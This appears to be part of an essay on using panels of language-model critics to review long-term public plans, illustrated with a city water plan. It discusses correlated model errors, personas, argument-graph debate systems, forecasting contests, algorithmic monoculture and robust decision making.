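Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that exchanging messages can't add information when every model has read the same material. Suppose $Y$ is the right answer, $X$ is what all the models read, $X_1,\dots,X_K$ is what each one reads privately, and $H$ is the transcript of their discussion. The quantity $I(Y;H \mid X)$ measures how much the transcript reveals about the answer to somebody who already has $X$. Everything in the transcript comes from the models' reading and from chance, so

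$$I(Y;H \mid X) \le I(Y;X_1,\dots,X_K \mid X).$$

If the private material adds nothing, the right-hand side is zero. For example, five critics who read only the water plan can't learn from one another that the town upstream has applied to take more water.

The theorem applies to a perfect reader. Real models overlook much of what they read, so discussion can still help them notice what they missed. The proof also doesn't cover models that remember different facts from training. But it does show one way to give critics something new to tell one another, which is to let each read documents the others haven't seen.

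Suppose the corrected water plan has 5 million litres a day to spare in its final year. One critic reads the upstream town's application, which would take 2.5 million litres. Another reads a planning file for a factory that needs 2 million. The third finds that the demand forecast left out the 2,000 new homes, which would use 0.7 million. Each critic would correctly report that the plan still has water to spare, but the three demands together would leave it short by 0.2 million litres a day.

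Models do poorly on what psychologists call hidden profiles, puzzles in which the evidence is split among the members of a group. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence among copies of an open-weight model, their debate did worse than guessing among the four options, and worse than a version in which the messages had the wrong content. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, split documents among models and passed only their answers to a final model. The final model was right 47.2% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 65.6% when it read the documents itself. On another set the figures were 74.7% and 91.0%.

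The water example would fail in the same way if the judge saw only three verdicts of "enough water". Each critic should quote the passage and figure it relies on, and the judge should add up the figures and have access to the documents. This takes more work than reading verdicts, but the evidence gives little reason to split the documents among critics without it.

### Personas and reworded requests

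Personas are easy to try, but they lowered accuracy in Ferreira and colleagues' test of small models. A panel given three nearly identical personas scored 4.3 points lower on school maths, 4.2 lower on academic questions and 7.3 lower on commonsense questions than the same panel without personas. Very different personas recovered part of the loss, but they didn't make the models' opening answers disagree any more often. The personas in this test were eccentric (one was a Zen master who spoke in riddles), so a sensible expert role might do less harm.

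Yang and colleagues found that agents with varied personas did better than agents sharing one, by up to 10.3 points in an eight-agent debate on school maths. This is compatible with the result from Ferreira and colleagues, who also found different personas better than similar ones. They alone tested panels without personas. For policy comments, DOCKET found that personas changed which side a model took more than which points it raised.

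Rewording the request is another easy remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their metaphor test on all 12 topics with five rewordings of the request. One described the model as a poet known for startling images, and another told it to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach. All five increased the spread of the answers as measured with embeddings, and the poet prompt more than tripled one measure of spread.

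The effect on ideas was smaller. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that a model could sort by idea. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which may have been chance. The share of answers that the model couldn't sort roughly doubled, and the researchers didn't measure quality. This supports asking critics to avoid the standard objection, but it doesn't show that the replacement will be sound. Models that avoid the favourite may also all move to the same second choice, as the census of one-word answers showed.

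Asking for many objections at once probably also helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared ways of collecting varied answers from 18 open-weight models and found that a single prompt for all the answers gave the most diverse set. A critic that has already listed "demand may not fall" can move on to a different objection.

Drafters can also vary the question they ask. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (Rosales and Miret, 2025), combining one model's votes on several framings of a yes-or-no question consistently beat combining different models' votes on a single framing. A drafter could ask one critic what would make the city run short of water, another who else depends on the river, and a third what the council would regret if it sold the land.

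### Choosing critics by what they all miss

A drafter might instead test many models and keep those whose errors are least correlated. Chen shows why correlations between pairs aren't enough. Suppose the city plants four errors in a draft and gives it to two panels of three critics, X, Y and Z:

| Planted error | First panel: missed by | Second panel: missed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | X, Y and Z |
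| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | Z |

In both panels, every critic misses two errors and every pair of critics misses one in common, so the correlations are identical. But the first panel as a whole finds all four errors, and the second never finds error 1.

Chen measured this directly on 67 models. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), more than twice the share their pairwise correlations implied. At least one model answered each of 79 difficult science questions correctly when choosing from a list of options, but all the models failed the same ten when they had to write their own answers. When reviewing a plan, a panel chosen for low correlation on multiple-choice tests may therefore make more of the same mistakes than those tests suggest.

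A better way to select critics is to give candidates drafts with planted errors and keep the combination that misses the fewest. This only tests for errors that somebody thought to plant. The chosen combination also needs to be checked on new drafts, because the best of many combinations will have done well partly by luck.

### How KITA AI turns disagreement into a result

KITA AI, the system by Mayoral-Macau and colleagues that gives models the identities of stakeholders, combines several of these remedies.

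The system starts by building a roster of stakeholders, optionally after searching the web for background. A language model proposes which differences between people matter for the policy, such as age or income, and gives each stakeholder a system of values. The user can also supply the differences and values instead. For the water plan, the roster might include a young family that needs a home, a farmer upstream and an official responsible for supplies during drought.

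Each stakeholder then puts forward a proposal in a form devised by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which separates a claim from its support. The family's argument might look like this:

- Claim: the city should release the reservoir site.
- Grounds: water use has fallen by 0.5% a year for 15 years.
- Warrant, the reason the grounds support the claim: a trend that has lasted 15 years is a fair guide to the next 30.
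- Qualifier: probably.
- Rebuttal, the condition that would defeat the claim: unless hotter summers or new industry slow the fall.

An opponent has to say which of these parts it disputes. KITA AI requires an objection to quote the argument it attacks, and treats an unanswered objection as conceded.

The exchange produces a graph in which each argument is a point and each attack is an arrow. To work out which proposals survive, KITA AI draws on a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues don't give the exact rule, but a standard cautious version accepts an argument only if accepted arguments defeat everything that attacks it. For a set $S$ of accepted arguments, let

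$$F(S) = \{x : \text{every attacker of } x \text{ is attacked by some member of } S\}.$$

The procedure starts with nothing accepted and applies $F$ until the set stops changing.

For example, argument A is the family's case for releasing the site, B is the official's objection that the trend is slowing, and C is the family's reply that the slowdown appears only in one year with a faulty meter. B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so $F(\varnothing) = \{C\}$. C attacks the only attacker of A, so $F(\{C\}) = \{A, C\}$. Applying $F$ again gives the same set, so the proposal to release the site is accepted.

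If the family had never replied, the graph would contain only A and B, and the procedure would accept B and reject A. If the family does reply and the official answers that the other meters show the same slowdown, B and C attack each other. Every argument then has an attacker, so $F(\varnothing)$ is empty and the procedure accepts nothing. At this point KITA AI reports the disagreement and the reasons for each position instead of taking a vote. It then assesses the proposals under several value systems, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

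In this version of the theory, all attacks count as equally strong. A weak reply defeats an objection as completely as a good one, and a sound argument is defeated if a model fails to answer an attack on it. A drafter should therefore read the arguments and treat the surviving proposals as a summary of who replied to whom.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tested KITA AI on new policy scenarios and on past ones, with web searches limited to material from before the real debate ended. They report no measurements showing that it finds more or better considerations than a single model asked for a list. Since the simulated stakeholders have the biases of the underlying models, the farmer and the official may both reflect one model's idea of what a farmer would want.

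### People as critics, and models in their meetings

People with a stake in a plan disagree sincerely without being told to. They can also offer evidence that no model has read. A water manager from the upstream town would know about the town's application, and a laundry owner would know how many days the business could survive without water. Earlier comparisons found that people's arguments on public questions were more varied than models'. Song cites Shin and others, who similarly found that, compared with expert reviews, model reviews of research papers concentrated on technical validity and overlooked novelty.

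Human critics can share blind spots too, especially if they all come from the same profession. A drafter should therefore choose them for what they know and what they stand to lose from the policy, and collect their objections before showing them any written by models. If they use a chatbot to prepare their comments, some of the variety will be lost.

Models can also help people disagree with one another. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* reports that Chiang and others added a model as devil's advocate to groups making risk predictions, and found that it could improve their decisions under the right conditions. However, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) warns that current systems often misjudge when to speak, which interrupts the conversation and weakens the objection.

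*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tried two roles for a language model in groups with senior and junior members. In one, the model itself questioned the prevailing opinion. In the other, junior members sent it confidential comments, which it rephrased and presented as its own opinion. The second role seems more promising for a policy meeting because a real person holds the view. But it hides what made sincere dissent effective in Nemeth's experiments, because the senior members don't know that anybody believes the objection. The person who raised it also can't defend it without giving up anonymity. It would be better for the model to say that it is passing on a colleague's view, provided the group is large enough to hide who sent it.

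### How strong the evidence is for each remedy

| Remedy | What it changes | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Critics from several developers | Which errors they find | Moderate if the models are about equally able; mixing in weak models often hurts |
| Separate reviews before any exchange | Preserves differences that already exist | Moderate; debate narrowed ideas even across model families |
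| Different documents for each critic | What the critics can tell one another | Strong in theory, poor in tests so far |
| Personas | Voice and the side taken | Weak for finding new points; can lower accuracy |
| Reworded requests and long lists | Wording, and how often the commonest idea appears | Moderate for variety, none for quality |
| Selection by planted errors | Faults that the whole panel misses | Sound reasoning, but little direct testing on policy drafts |
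| Stakeholder debate (KITA AI) | How the system reports disagreement | No measured gain |
| People with their own stake or knowledge | Which facts and priorities enter the review | Good evidence for sincere dissent among people; indirect for policy drafts |
| A model as devil's advocate in a meeting | How closely people examine their own choice | Early and mixed |

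## Plans that run for decades and institutions that share the same models

Many of the mistakes models make soon become apparent. If every model a water company consults underestimates next week's demand, the company finds out next week and can correct the forecast or change models. A plan that runs for decades has no such check, because officials make the main decisions before the evidence arrives.

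The drafter of the water plan forecasts that demand will fall by 0.5% a year, and a critic forecasts 0.3%. The two forecasts differ by less than 0.4 million litres a day after one year and by 1.8 million after five. One hot summer could change demand by more than that, so it might take ten years of meter readings to tell which forecast was right. The council decides about the reservoir site this year, and if it releases the land, people will be living there long before then. If all the critics had learned the 0.5% figure from the same planning documents, the whole panel could be wrong for a decade without anybody noticing.

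The danger grows when many institutions consult the same models. Suppose five cities along one river each have a 20% chance of releasing land that they turn out to need. On average one city runs short, whether or not their mistakes are independent. If the mistakes are independent, a city that runs short can usually buy water from its neighbours, and all five run short only about once in 3,000 cases. If they all rely on the same forecast, they run short together one time in five, and nobody has water to sell.

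### What forecasting contests can show

Forecasting contests come closest to testing models on the future. Metaculus, a website where people and programs estimate the chances of future events, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 lead is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding the weaker bots to the best ten made the team much worse.

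The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different test. Superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compares new models with a human score from 2024. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because its professionals forecast in the same season as the bots.

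All these questions resolve within months. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander explains that researchers study short-term forecasts because they don't want to wait fifty years for a result. The only long-term study he mentions covers human forecasts over 25 years. A planner also needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely a shortage is if the council releases the site. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected steady improvement but thought the models were still behind the best human forecasters.

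Good forecasters can also share a large mistake. According to Astral Codex Ten, people and AI systems with strong forecasting records have underestimated AI progress every year. It gives the example of a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. A thirty-year plan for pensions or energy has to assume some rate of AI progress, and the drafter, the critics and the outside experts could all be wrong about it in the same direction.

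### Three models that count as little more than one

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how closely models' forecasting errors match. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for each of 568 events that Metaculus had already resolved. The error is $p - o$, where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

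Put into the formula for the effective number of critics, 0.77 gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.77} \approx 1.2.$$

Three people with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 would count as 1.9 to 2.5 independent people. Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3 for the models, but the formula gives that figure for an unlimited number of such models.

Part of the 0.77 comes from events that nobody could foresee. If one forecaster answers 40% to every question and another answers 60%, they disagree every time, yet their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, because both errors change only with the outcome. The figure therefore shows that averaging these three models would barely reduce the error, but not that they hold the same mistaken beliefs. Spiro also took the human range from earlier research instead of measuring it on these 568 questions, where people's errors would depend on the same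 outcomes. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared belief, since all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

The three models were also old, dating from 2024, and poorly prompted, since they were asked for a number with no explanation. All three were much less accurate than the Metaculus community. The best of them had an average squared error of 0.161, against the community's 0.084. The leading bots have since caught up with professionals, but nobody has published the same correlation for those bots.

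Spiro then tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. The test compared the community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The community moved towards the models' answers, but mostly because its later forecasts and those answers were both closer to the truth. After allowing for the outcome, people had moved about 2% of the way towards the models, which was not statistically different from zero.

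This null result is weak evidence because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the second forecast came two months after ChatGPT appeared. Forecasters on Metaculus are also skilled and track their accuracy, so they have less reason to defer to a chatbot than a busy official does.

Human forecasters' errors already resembled the models' before ChatGPT launched. Forecasters overestimated the chances of technology events by 25 percentage points, as the models did, and the pattern across five topics was similar. Spiro concludes that models learned human biases from their training text. The evidence is thin, because that period had only 16 technology questions and the resemblance disappeared after the launch. If Spiro is right, though, a model acting as critic will tend to confirm the assumptions planners had already written into their documents, and the planners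 may mistake this for a second opinion.

### When every institution chooses the better adviser

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that institutions can all end up worse off by choosing the more accurate adviser, even without an unexpected shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking if both use it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

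In an invented example, two cities each need an engineer, and only one of the three candidates is good. A city's own evaluator ranks the good candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Otherwise, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or third. The table gives the chance of hiring the good engineer.

| | City A | City B | Either city |
|---|---|---|---|
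| Both use their own evaluators | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.3% |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 37.5% | 85.0% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

City A gains by switching to the algorithm. City B then gains by switching too, since its chance rises from 37.5% to 40%. Both choices are sensible, but they leave both cities slightly worse off than when they started. When the cities use separate evaluators, the second to hire can often find the engineer the first overlooked, whereas a shared list ranks the same candidate last for everybody.

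The loss is small in this example, as it was in the cases that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated. In one it was about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average value per firm fell from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when each firm picks the adviser that suits it best, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best combination of advisers. The proof assumes that an adviser is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If advisers are biased badly enough to break that condition, the loss has no limit. The models that recommended the long-term option to nearly every company might break it for some decisions.

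Cities can all adopt the same policy, so they don't compete for it as they do for an engineer. For cases like this, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, raise what they call perhaps the most compelling objection to a single shared adviser. In their model, people choose in turn between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. Either everyone sees the whole record, or separate groups each see only their own. Over a long enough period, society is more likely to end up unable to tell which option is better when everyone sees the whole record.

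Suppose a new method of finding leaks is better than the old one but, by bad luck, fails in its first few trials. Cities that share one record drop it and never learn more. If a group of cities has a 20% chance of making this mistake, the chance that three groups with separate records all make it is less than 1%.

Variety among policies is more valuable when each policy takes years to carry out. A city can try a new leak detector for a month and then try another, but a reservoir takes 12 years, so one city can learn from at most two in 30 years. Planners can compare several slow policies within a working lifetime only if different places try different ones at the same time. If critics recommended the same policy everywhere, planners would have fewer to compare.

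### Why sharing a model may do less harm

Hedden and Raghavan nevertheless conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think. They point out that people make shared mistakes too. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive candidates. The theory compares a single algorithm with evaluators who err independently, but city planners copy one another. If a country's cities all copied the same consultancy in 2015, they would lose little variety by copying the same model now.

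A shared adviser can also combine what separate advisers know. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. Firms that shared one ordinary estimate of each candidate did worst, and firms with separate estimates did better. Firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best, because every decision then used all the information. This requires someone to keep making the separate estimates, which Hedden and Raghavan doubt is practical. Averaging would also add little if the models' errors matched as closely as those of the models Spiro tested.

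Shared standards also have ordinary benefits. If forty cities use the same demand forecast and one finds a mistake, all forty can correct it. A common definition of a dry year lets a regulator compare their plans. Hedden and Raghavan also reply that a firm can profit by finding candidates its rivals overlook, but this argument is weaker for governments, since few residents will move away because a neighbouring city has a better plan for 2050.

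### What happens to people who use models

Help from AI may improve individual pieces of work while making them more alike. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had people write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative, with the largest gains for the less creative writers, but the assisted stories resembled one another more than the unassisted ones did.

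In a 2026 Nature study of more than 40 million papers, Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues found a similar pattern in science. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but AI use was associated with a range of topics nearly 5% narrower. Most of the AI-assisted papers used older kinds of AI, not chatbots, and scientists who adopt AI may choose topics with plenty of data anyway. The experiment on stories gives better evidence of cause, but a story of a few sentences is very different from a national strategy.

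Both results follow the same pattern as the hiring model. Each writer or scientist has a good reason to use the tool, but their combined work becomes less varied. A ministry that checked only whether its own drafts had improved would miss this loss of variety. It would have to compare its drafts with those of other ministries.

### Checking a plan without waiting for the outcome

No published study appears to have tested whether criticism by language models improves a plan of ten years or more. Planners have ways to check a plan before its outcome is known, and they can use models in those checks.

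Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research institute, begins with a plan instead of a forecast, so nobody has to agree on which future is most likely. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and change the plan or compare it with others.

For the water plan, the analysts could vary the yearly fall in demand and the supply in a dry year. The table shows the spare water the city would have without a reservoir in the plan's final year, in millions of litres a day.

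| Dry-year supply | Demand falls 0.1% a year | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −24.7 | −14.5 | −4.9 | +4.2 |
| 160 | −14.7 | −4.5 | +5.1 | +14.2 |
| 170 | −4.7 | +5.5 | +15.1 | +24.2 |

The city runs short in six of the twelve futures. This shows that the plan depends on the supply figure as well as on demand, although the drafter and the critics argued only about demand. The chance of a shortage isn't necessarily 50%, since nobody has said how likely each future is.

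Analysts can then compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. Suppose that keeping the site costs £50 million in delayed homes, and that releasing it and then running short costs £400 million more than building the reservoir in time. Releasing the site has a regret of £350 million in the six futures with a shortage, and keeping it has a regret of £50 million in the other six. A council that wants to limit its worst regret would keep the site. On average, releasing it is better only if the chance of a shortage is below one in eight. The council therefore has to judge whether the chance is above or below that, which is much easier than forecasting demand in 30 years.

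The method covers only the futures someone chose, so it can still miss a risk that everyone choosing them overlooked. The table, for example, has no column for the town upstream. Language models can write the program and run thousands of futures, but if they also choose what varies, they may all leave out the same thing. People who know the river should therefore add to the list of what varies before anyone runs the program.

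Backtesting means giving critics a past policy and comparing their response with what happened. KITA AI, the stakeholder debate system, has a mode for this. Because a model may have memorized how the real debate ended, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues added a second mode that alters the past scenario and checks whether the proposals change to fit. They report no accuracy figures for either mode. The backtest measures whether the system can predict the outcome of the debate, but not whether the policy the government chose worked 20 years later.

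Memorization is a serious obstacle to testing models on old plans. All three models were extremely confident and right on 27% of the questions Spiro used, which suggests that they had seen the answers in training. According to Astral Codex Ten, the ideal test would use a model with no knowledge of modern events. Such a model could review a plan from 1990 fairly if enough text from before 1990 existed to make it a competent critic.

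Finally, a plan can state in advance which measurements would change it. Under the compromise for the water plan, the city would start on the reservoir if demand averaged more than 173 million litres a day over three years around the tenth year. Meter readings are useful because they don't depend on what any model learned in training. But if weather moves demand by about 3 million litres from year to year, a three-year average would fall on the wrong side of the threshold about one time in six, whichever forecast was right. A five-year average would cut that to about one in ten but delay the decision.

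Critics should state their objections so that measurements can test them. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that nobody can score a vague forecast, and that the problem is often worse over long periods. No measurement could disprove "Demand may prove resilient", but a critic could instead forecast next year's demand, the number of homes connected by 2030 and whether the town upstream will get its licence. After a few years the city would know which critics had forecast well over short periods. That record would not show which critic was right about 2056, but the council could use it at the ten-year review, when it decides whether to start digging.
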